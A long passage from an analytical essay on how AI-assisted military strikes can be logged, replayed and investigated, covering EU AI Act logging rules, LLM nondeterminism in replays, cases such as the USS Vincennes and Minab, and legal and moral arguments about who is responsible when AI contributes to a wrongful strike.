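Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main legislation on AI, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

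Article 12 lists no specific fields for most systems. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, it requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is much more than a record of approval alone, but it doesn't include what the screen showed, how long anyone looked at it, or inputs that produced no match. Those unmatched inputs would matter if the system had overlooked someone.

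Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That would be far too short for a strike like the one on Minab, where the Pentagon's investigation alone has taken longer. The CEN draft is better. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, it would require developers to keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take decades for a military system.

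None of this binds armed forces when they use AI for war. According to the legal journal Verfassungsblog, negotiators added an exclusion late in the talks for systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers even an unmodified commercial product if its use is exclusively military. The official reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military matters. But Additional Protocol I's duty to verify targets does not specify which software events to log.

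Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice. A system that matches faces at a border could serve either purpose, and depending on which label applies, the Act might require its operator to keep full logs, or require no logs.

A European army could still write Article 12's requirements and CEN's retention rule into its contracts. This would take little extra work for some suppliers. For example, a company that sells the same face-matching software to the police will have to build the logging functions anyway.

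## Reconstructing an AI-assisted decision after an incident

Even with a complete log, investigators have to work out why a strike happened. The laws of war require states to suppress violations but don't prescribe how to investigate them. Each state therefore has wide discretion over what evidence to collect and how to judge it, according to the legal forum Just Security. To tell an accident from a breach, an investigator has to establish what the people involved knew or had reason to know, which is harder when some of their information came from a model.

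### Seven steps

Suppose the strike on the warehouse goes ahead and kills the food wholesaler's workers. An investigator could take these steps:

1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, the model, its settings and the databases before routine updates overwrite them, and note everyone who handles the copies.
2. Build the timeline. Put the events from every log on one clock, correcting for clocks that ran fast or slow.
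3. Establish what each person's screen displayed, as distinct from what the system held.
4. Replay the model on the saved inputs and check whether it gives the logged output.
5. Change one input at a time, such as the warehouse's database category, and see whether the output changes.
6. Interview the people, if possible before they have seen the recordings or compared their memories.
7. Compare what people remember with what the system recorded, and try to explain every disagreement.

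The order is flexible. Memories fade, so interviews should start within days, even if the replay takes months.

### Three findings that need separate evidence

To establish that AI was used, an investigator only has to show that a model's output was among the material people worked from, and one log entry can be enough to show this.

To find that the output was wrong, the investigator has to compare it with what was there that day. It also matters whether the error began in the data or in the model. The ranking model put the warehouse first because somebody had left an old category in the database, whereas the detector mislabelled the timber lorry even though the picture was accurate.

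The hardest finding to establish is that the output affected what happened, because this depends on what people would have done otherwise. Suppose a patrol had also mistaken the lorry for a launcher, and the commander had approved the strike on the patrol's report before the detector ran. AI was used and its output was wrong, but the strike would have happened without that output. If the detector had labelled the lorry correctly, though, the conflict with the patrol's report might have made someone look again. The investigator therefore has to state whether they are comparing what happened with a case where there was no output or one where the output was correct.

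### Why a replay can give a different output

The simplest reason is that the original system no longer exists. Suppliers update and retire models, and Maven's language model supplier reportedly changed in 2026. The supplier has to agree to preserve the model, along with the software and hardware needed to run it. Storage is not much of an obstacle, since a model with 235 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 470 gigabytes.

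The replay must also use the saved copy of the database, because someone may since have corrected the warehouse's category in the live one. If so, a replay on the live database would have the model rank the warehouse as a food store, and the result would wrongly suggest that the model was never at fault.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the software draws one. Repeating the draws exactly requires the random numbers from the original run. Engineers can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token.

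Even then, the output can vary because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in one common format, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits. In the first line, the computer rounds this sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and a tiny difference matters when two tokens are almost equally probable.

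In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

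Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up long sums. The output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, which one headquarters' log of its own prompts would not record. Many people instead attribute the variation to chips finishing their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order.

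Rewriting the calculations to keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A headquarters could probably accept that delay for planned targets, since people take far longer to read a draft than the model takes to write it.

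But the fix has to be in place on the day of the strike. If engineers install it only for the investigation, the replay will give the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the commander saw. The replay also has to use the same chips and software versions as the original run, because a change in either can alter the rounding.

Without the fix, the investigator can run the replay many times and compare the part of the output that matters, such as which target ranked first. If the warehouse ranks first in 8 of 1,000 replays, the logged ranking was unusual but possible. If it ranks first in none of them, the true rate under these conditions is probably below about 0.3%, and the investigator should suspect a changed model, a missing input or an altered log.

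### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the language model ranks the warehouse first in 90 of 100 replays. The investigator removes the email in which the commander calls it "the missile depot", and the warehouse then comes first in 40 of 100 replays. If the email never lowers the warehouse's rank, 50 of the 90 first-place rankings, or about 56%, depended on it. So the warehouse probably came first in the commander's ranking because of the email, but nobody can be sure about that one run.

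Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. In the earlier hypothetical model, where either a heat signature or a military listing was enough, removing only one barely changes the score, so the investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Only removing both would show that they did. With ten inputs, testing each one and every pair takes 55 altered runs, which is manageable for a ranking model but slow for a language model if each run must be repeated 100 times.

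Rerunning the model with altered input can show whether the ranking would have changed, but not whether the commander would have decided differently. The commander might still have struck the warehouse if it had ranked second. The timeline usually provides the best evidence of how much the ranking influenced the decision. If staff had nominated the warehouse a week before the model ran, the ranking probably mattered less than if nobody had mentioned the building until it appeared at the top of the list.

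### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. Like many current decision support systems, the ship's Aegis combat system merged sensor data into one picture for the crew, but it had no language model or learned image detector. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, is still a good example of most of the seven steps.

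The Navy sent the ship's data tapes to a laboratory in Virginia by hand, under a chain of custody. Engineers recovered the aircraft's path second by second, along with the data available on the operators' consoles and the buttons they pressed. The investigators then fitted the testimony into that timeline. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Several of the crew remembered something else:

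| Crew member | What he remembered | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots, about a minute before launch | 12,000 feet and climbing at 380 knots |
| Air controller | 7,700 feet when the aircraft was 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet |
| Operator preparing the last radio warning | 7,800 feet at about 450 knots | No such altitude until after the missiles hit |

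The investigators also found possible sources for some of the errors. The identification supervisor had seen a military transponder code and reported an F-14 fighter, but the Aegis track of the airliner never contained that code. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time, his indicator was still set to receive replies from the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. Nobody could confirm which aircraft it was. An investigator with only the tapes might have thought the supervisor had imagined the code.

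The reported descent was harder to explain. Fogarty suggested that a petty officer might have confused range with altitude, since the range really was falling. His other suggestion was that stress had led the petty officer to fit the data to the attack he expected, which the medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". Three others supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but it was unclear whether they had reached it independently.

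The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, and his crew correctly told him it was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out a mistake over the old number. His timeline shows that a console selected track 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed two of the crew remembered for the airliner, though it doesn't prove that the captain received data on the wrong aircraft.

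What the captain could see is a separate matter. The large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude in real time, and his was set to follow a gunfight with Iranian boats. An officer who saw the aircraft slowly rising stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. (Kahn and colleagues' account, in which Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, goes too far. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.)

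Senior officers who agreed about the tapes disagreed about whether Rogers would have fired without the false report. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching the ship and had not answered warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

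In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe added that the report of a descent came after Rogers had permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. This timing doesn't rule out the report's influence. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and chose to wait, so something later may have persuaded him. It could have been the report of a descent or the shrinking distance, and the tapes can't show which because the reported altitude and the distance changed at the same time.

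### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Helicopters hit a van about 300 metres away, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Shabibi (2026) gives the same account in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, written for another outlet, so the second article adds no independent confirmation.

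If the account is right, AI was used and correctly identified a vehicle on the road. Without that output, the attack probably would not have happened, or at least not when it did, since nobody else had noticed the van. Investigators who checked only whether the algorithm had made a mistake would have found none and missed how its output contributed to the deaths.

The dispute is over what the people in the van intended. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces. Barakat told NPR (2023) that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press by the shortest route, and that none of them knew about the raid. Both accounts could describe the same movement, since a van driving home through the village would also have been approaching the troops.

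An investigator would want to know how long the van had been on screen before the attack, and whether anyone had seen it do anything other than approach. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Any investigator who didn't know about Maven would have had no reason to save its detections.

Maven's record at the time is relevant to how much the commander should have relied on it. A Lawfare review of Manson's book reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time, although in one raid an algorithm found a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. That record would have been a good reason to check whether the object was a vehicle, but it wouldn't have helped anyone judge the driver's intent.

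### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the operation, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies that civilian as al-Rawi.

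That same month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said Maven's computer vision helped find the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

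The two statements are compatible if "no indication" meant only that nobody had come across any evidence. The significance of that depends on whether investigators looked for any. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

Suppose Moore's statement makes someone 80% confident that Maven helped find the car, and that a proper search of the logs would find traces of AI in 95% of the strikes that used it. That person's confidence should fall to about 17% if investigators made that search and found nothing, but stay at 80% if they never searched. Central Command hasn't explained what its investigators checked.

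Moore was also talking about the operation as a whole, so his statement doesn't prove that Maven selected this car. Even if Maven did select it, the output may have been right. It is unclear from the public account whether the car was the intended target. If it was, the investigator would need to ask whether anyone had checked for bystanders.

Finding out whether AI was used shouldn't require an investigation. Airwars reports that the US agency that runs Maven has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that disclosure into the target folder, a spokesperson could check there whether AI was used. Working out whether the output was wrong or decisive would still take the other steps.

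### Explanations that come after the event

Months after the warehouse strike, an investigator might compute a Shapley breakdown of the building's score, or ask the language model why it ranked the building first. Both the breakdown and the answer would be new outputs. The breakdown could be good evidence about the model, but it can't have been the commander's reason if the commander never saw it. The language model's answer is weaker evidence, like any justification it writes after its output, and news of the strike in the prompt might influence the answer.

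The investigator should record when each explanation was made and which version of the model produced it. The account of why the commander acted should include only reasons that were displayed, written or spoken before the approval. Later explanations belong with the replay results.

People's explanations also change. Nine and a half hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes's message to its superiors still gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty concluded that the 7,800 feet the air controller remembered was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit, so data from after the firing had apparently become part of the stated reason for firing.

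The captain of the nearby frigate Sides had judged the aircraft harmless. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he took it for an airliner. But the reasons for his judgment in the U.S. Department of Defense report include the F-14's capability against ships, which suggests he may have thought it was a fighter that posed little danger. An investigator who had only the Command's later account might credit him with an identification he never made.

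Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once you know it. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will find the climbing altitude obvious. Rogers had less than four minutes, during a gunfight, between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. But hindsight bias doesn't excuse every error. Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers could have checked the altitude on the console directly in front of him, so the correct figure was available in time.

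The opposite mistake is to judge the captain only by what he believed. Crowe wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". That may be a fair judgement of Rogers, but investigators also have to find out why he received false reports from his crew.

Investigators can limit hindsight bias by showing the warehouse folder to officers who don't know what happened. Ten officers could each review 20 folders under the original time limit, without being told that one of the strikes had gone wrong. If nine of them send the warehouse back because its database entry is old, the original reviewers probably should have noticed too. If only one does, the screen or the procedure is more likely at fault. Officers in a quiet room would probably catch more than tired staff in a war, so the test is better evidence that an error was hard to see than that someone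 was careless.

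## Who is responsible, and what the records can prove

Even if investigators find that a reviewer was careless, there may be nobody to prosecute, because carelessness alone is rarely a war crime. It can still be a disciplinary offence or make the state liable. A log entry may be decisive in one of these kinds of case but hardly matter in another.

### Five forms of responsibility

If the strike on the warehouse killed the food wholesaler's workers, five kinds of case could follow:

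| Form of responsibility | What someone would have to show | Record that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal | The person meant to attack civilians or a civilian building, or knew that they were doing so | The commander opened a report that the navy had left and a food wholesaler had moved in, then approved the strike |
| Command | Subordinates committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | Reports of earlier unlawful strikes reached the commander, and no order followed |
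| State | The state's forces broke a rule that binds the state | The screen displayed a warning about the old entry, and someone dismissed it |
| Disciplinary | The person had a duty and neglected it | The procedure required a look at a recent image, and the reviewer never opened one |
| Contractor | The company broke its contract or supplied a defective product | The company's tests had revealed a fault, and it did not tell the buyer |

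The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high bar for convicting individuals. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges, ruling on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, took this to mean virtual certainty. A commander who sincerely believed that the warehouse held missiles would probably not meet that test, even if the belief was poorly founded. Dismissing a warning that the database entry was six years old would show that the commander was aware of a risk, but not that they knew the building was civilian.

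This standard is awkward to apply to error rates. At the port in the earlier example, half of the detector's alerts were false. A commander who struck ten targets on these alerts alone would know that each strike had an even chance of being wrong, which is far from virtual certainty. But the chance that all ten were right is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰), so the commander could be virtually certain of hitting at least one wrong object. Judging the strikes together would not separate this commander from a careful headquarters, which is even more certain to make a mistake if it hits 1,000 targets with a 1% error rate. Unlike the headquarters, the commander could easily have reduced the risk, but that is a question of recklessness, which Article 30 normally leaves out.

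Other courts have applied a lower standard. In 2003, in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. Before such a court, a dismissed warning might be the central evidence. The UN-backed mission's finding on Minab, as Hindustan Times quotes it, attributes a war crime to the United States, so it doesn't settle what any one officer knew. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the ICC at the time of the strike.

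Command responsibility, under Article 28, has a lower standard of knowledge. A commander can be liable if they should have known, given the circumstances, that forces under their control were committing crimes or about to. But subordinates must have committed a crime. If the analyst, the operator and the lawyer all made honest mistakes about the warehouse, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. A model can't count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because the Statute applies only to people.

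A state's responsibility usually doesn't depend on who clicked. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a warring state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable for compensation where they break the rules. A claim about the warehouse would depend on whether those forces did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab as proof that US forces failed to do this. A claim against a state can arguably combine what one analyst knew with what another officer approved, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what a single person knew.

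Enforcement against states is weak. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House responded to the UN finding by saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

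Disciplinary cases are easier to bring. US military law punishes dereliction of duty, which includes neglect by someone who should have known of the duty. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match in time. The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. The record of the crew's message was good evidence that headquarters had missed a check, but it didn't show that anyone knew the building was a hospital.

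Suits against contractors face other obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers only the supplier knew about. A dated email warning of a detector's failures near woods could therefore protect the company and weaken the position of the officers who read it. Even evidence of a hidden fault might never reach trial. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the makers of the Aegis system and the US government, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the harm arose from combat.

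Responsibility also depends partly on the contract. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites people familiar with Palantir's contracts who said that the US government is responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users can come to expect an AI system to do things outside its formal role. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch old intelligence, and training slides, sales demonstrations and support emails could show where they got that idea. If it came from the supplier, the contract alone would not settle who was responsible.

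### The argument that nobody is responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly answer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. A learning system follows patterns that it has taken from data, which nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
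3. So neither its maker nor its operator has enough control over some of its errors.
4. The system can't answer for them either.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for those errors.

Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for its deaths. Programmers who disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong target pass that risk on to its users. The commander sends out the weapon but does not choose what it attacks, and punishing a machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

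His argument concerned weapons that choose their own targets. In decision support, a person approves each target, so the argument holds only if that person could not realistically have caught the error. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, describes such a case, in which an operator under time pressure trusts a system's high confidence and authorises a strike on a misidentified building. The fault might lie with the operator, the developers, the commander who approved the system's deployment, or nobody.

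For the warehouse, the third premise is false, because everyone involved could have foreseen that database entries go out of date. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contributed a little: whoever failed to report the navy's departure, the analysts who didn't review the entry, the designers who left the review date off the screen, and the commander. Minab looks similar. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

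The timber lorry is a better example of a gap. If nobody knew that the detector confused cranes with launchers, nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. But people could still have foreseen that the detector would make some mistakes, and someone decided that a label and a score were enough for a strike.

One objection is that a human always authorised the system's use and is responsible for its errors, just as someone who fires an inaccurate gun is responsible for where the shells land, even though they couldn't predict each one. This argument works well if the person knew roughly how inaccurate the weapon was. It is less convincing if a supplier told the commander that the detector was "95% accurate" and nobody explained that half of its alerts would be false. The log should therefore preserve the accuracy figures and limits that the commander had seen.

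A person can also authorise an attack before knowing who it will hit. The record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing, includes an August 2026 New York Times report about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. Someone who only launches a drone like that is in this position, and Sparrow's argument is much stronger there than in a headquarters where staff have several minutes for each target.

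The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes a different objection in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022). She argues that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, already leaves no one accountable for most accidental harm, so AI mostly exposes an existing gap rather than creating a new one. Kunduz is consistent with her argument, since human error led to 42 deaths and no criminal charges. Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain wartime harms without a criminal conviction. That would help the wholesaler's families whether the mistake came from a network or a tired analyst. But if AI lets a force strike many more targets, it can also increase the number of accidental harms for which no one is held accountable.

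In *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control?* (2022), the international criminal lawyer Marta Bo examines how programmers can control a system's later behaviour through design decisions made before an attack. Suppose a test team finds that the detector labels half of all timber lorries as launchers, and a manager deletes the result and ships the product. The manager could not control the label on the day of a strike, but could have let operators know that it was unreliable. Commanders also make choices before an attack, when they accept a system with known faults or decide how much checking its outputs need.

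Bo's approach makes the moral gap much smaller. It helps prosecutors less, because they would still have to prove the required intent and a link to an armed conflict, which is difficult when the code was written years before the war. Part of Matthias's gap remains for honest errors that reasonable testing would not have found. These are probably a small share of the cases in which AI contributes to a wrongful strike, since so many of those cases also involve old data, missed checks or poor instructions.

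### Whether logs and explanations would close the gap

A good log solves the problem when nobody is held responsible because nobody can establish who approved the strike or what the screen displayed. If everyone knows what happened and the law doesn't punish it, as at Kunduz, a better log only records the events in more detail. Closing that legal gap would take a new rule, such as liability for recklessness or compensation without fault.

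A log made during the strike can also show that an error was avoidable. For instance, it might record that ten earlier reviewers had rejected the detector's labels near woods and that nobody passed this on. In that case, the eleventh error was foreseeable, although the eleventh reviewer might still be blameless.

Explanations can help if they reach someone before the decision. If the operator saw a faithful heat map that highlighted the trees around the timber lorry and approved the strike anyway, they took a risk they could have recognised. A heat map engineers compute a month later can still show that a developer should have found the fault.

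Warnings can therefore shift responsibility from one person to another, sometimes unfairly. If all 1,000 old database entries in the earlier example carry the same warning, every reviewer who approves a target is recorded as dismissing a warning, even though it couldn't help them find the ten bad entries. After a bad strike, the institution can cite that warning against the reviewer. A specific warning, such as an analyst's report that the navy had left, would be much stronger evidence against a reviewer who ignored it.

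An organisation that fears liability might instead prefer software that doesn't warn anyone, because a commander who never saw a warning can't have dismissed it. The log should record who decided which warnings the software would display, so that somebody also has to answer for leaving one out.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the most serious breaches, and to suppress other violations. Just Security argues that focusing only on war crimes would miss poor training, insufficient testing and other systemic causes, which may be more common in incidents that involve AI. It also notes that critics have often accused states of describing incidents with systemic causes as accidents.

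The most detailed advice is in the *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, which the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019. The guidelines don't bind states. They distinguish criminal investigations of suspected war crimes from administrative investigations, which can look at other violations and systemic failures. Under the guidelines, an effective investigation is independent, impartial, thorough, prompt, and as transparent as circumstances allow.

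The guidelines were not written for AI, but their principles apply fairly directly to AI records. An investigation can be thorough and prompt only if the force starts saving records before anyone complains. In the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, for example, the question of whether AI had helped select the target came up long after the event. Just Security cites an ICRC recommendation to "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence. Since text logs are cheap to store, a force would struggle to argue that saving them is not feasible.

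Roles also need to be recorded before anything goes wrong. Just Security points out that investigators have to establish who was supposed to know and do what, and that with AI these people may include programmers and engineers who made their decisions long before the attack. In the warehouse case, a one-page list of who was responsible for the age of the data, the warning settings and the choice of model might save weeks of interviews.

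Independence is harder for a technical system to provide. Admiral Cooper ordered the investigation into his own command's strike on Minab. The investigating general came from outside, but a commander with an interest in the outcome still had influence over when anyone else learned of it. A separate Just Security article on Minab describes the reported death toll as the largest from any single US attack since 1991 and calls for a credible investigation and for measures against individuals where merited.

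### Whether approval shows control

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI is "not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas. The Pentagon places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. This rule is sensible because it stops officers from blaming software, but establishing who actually had control requires evidence about each decision.

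In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Pilot error contributed to the crash, but so did automation that had left the pilots with little practice for such an emergency.

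Witnesses raised similar doubts on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Lantos Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance discussed the approval button, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA discussed human discernment, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed auditing after the event.

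A button press shows that someone with the right account allowed the strike, but not that they could tell a sound target from a bad one or were free to refuse. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether "a human" had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A simple yes would tell them little, because the person might have studied a recent image or only glanced at an old category.

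An auditor could use an exercise to measure how well a reviewer tells sound targets from faulty ones. Suppose a reviewer approves all 1,000 targets on a list. The list may have been excellent, or the reviewer may approve everything. If the auditor adds 20 targets with known faults and the reviewer sends back 18 of them, the approvals are some evidence that the other targets are sound. If the reviewer sends back only two, and also sends back a tenth of the sound targets, the review is no better than picking targets at random. Reviewers may do better or worse under the pressure of a war, so the auditor should also check how long they spent on live targets and which sources they opened.

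The records contain less evidence of whether a reviewer was free to reject a target. A reviewer may be able to see that the warehouse entry is old, but have a commander who demands 100 approved targets by midnight. Useful evidence would include how often a senior officer reversed a rejection, and whether reviewers who rejected many targets lost their posts.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who approves a bad target. A reviewer who had 14 minutes, a link to a recent image and the authority to send the target back did have control, and should answer for not using it. *Case Study*, a UK training card produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a reasonable middle position on a hypothetical strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. It keeps commanders ultimately accountable but makes developers responsible for the system's accuracy and the armed forces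 responsible for training and guidelines. It also calls for the system to highlight uncertainty and offer alternatives. If the screen had hidden the uncertainty, more of the responsibility would fall on the people who designed and bought it.

### How records can mislead

A detailed log can lead investigators to blame the wrong person because it covers some people better than others. The warehouse operator's clicks are logged to the second, but the order that halved the review time might be in an email on another network, and the decision to cut civilian-protection staff might be in a budget file. An investigator who starts from the targeting log will learn a lot about the operator and almost nothing about the people who set the deadline. Officials told Bloomberg, as Zee News reported, that no member of a civilian harm mitigation team had reviewed the site at Minab. A log of operators' clicks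 would not explain why. To prevent misplaced blame, a force could add to each day's target list the staffing level, the deadline and the names of the people who set them.

Record-keeping can also become a formality. If the software won't release a target until someone ticks "civilian harm considered", nearly every target will have a tick, including those for which nobody considered civilian harm. The tick may then protect the institution better than no record would, because a spokesperson can truthfully say that staff completed every required step. A short free-text answer to "What civilian activity did you look for, and where?" is harder to fake, although people will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

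A language model could write the commander's stated reasons, and the file may then contain a careful argument that no human made or even read. A court that treated this argument as evidence of the commander's reasoning would be wrong about whether the commander had reasoned that way, which is the most important fact for intent. The log therefore needs to record which words the model wrote, which ones a person changed, and how long the text was open before the commander signed it.

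Secrecy causes a different problem. A letter of 13 July 2026, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), said that Congress and the public still had not received the findings on Minab more than four months after the strike, and argued that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials involved in the inquiry told the newspaper that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

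Victims and outside courts can establish some things without the military's help. Zee News reports that weapons analysts used fragments to identify the missile at Minab as a Tomahawk. Evidence like this can support a claim against a state, but it can't show which officer saw a warning. Secrecy therefore protects individuals, including senior ones, more than it protects the state. Secrecy can also hurt a junior officer who objected but can't publish the record that proves it.

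Some secrecy is justified, since a log may reveal how a satellite or an informant found a target. A military could still release the dates of the data, the checks staff made and the roles of the people who approved the strike, without releasing the intelligence itself. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could compare that summary with the full log.

Publishing everything would have a drawback too, because staff may settle their doubts by phone if any logged doubt could later end a career. The US Air Force deals with a similar problem after aircraft accidents by holding two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses that commanders won't use their statements to punish them, while a separate accident board gathers evidence that the public and the courts can see. A headquarters could adopt the same split for interviews after a strike. But it shouldn't extend the promise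 to the audit log, because the operator's dismissed warning and the commander's approval may be the only evidence of what they knew before the attack.

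## What military rules require and how far they are followed

The Pentagon's AI principles include one called "traceable", but it doesn't require a headquarters to log its operators' warnings and approvals. NATO and the British Ministry of Defence have similar principles, and the differences in wording affect what an operator or an investigator could demand under each.

### Three principles compared

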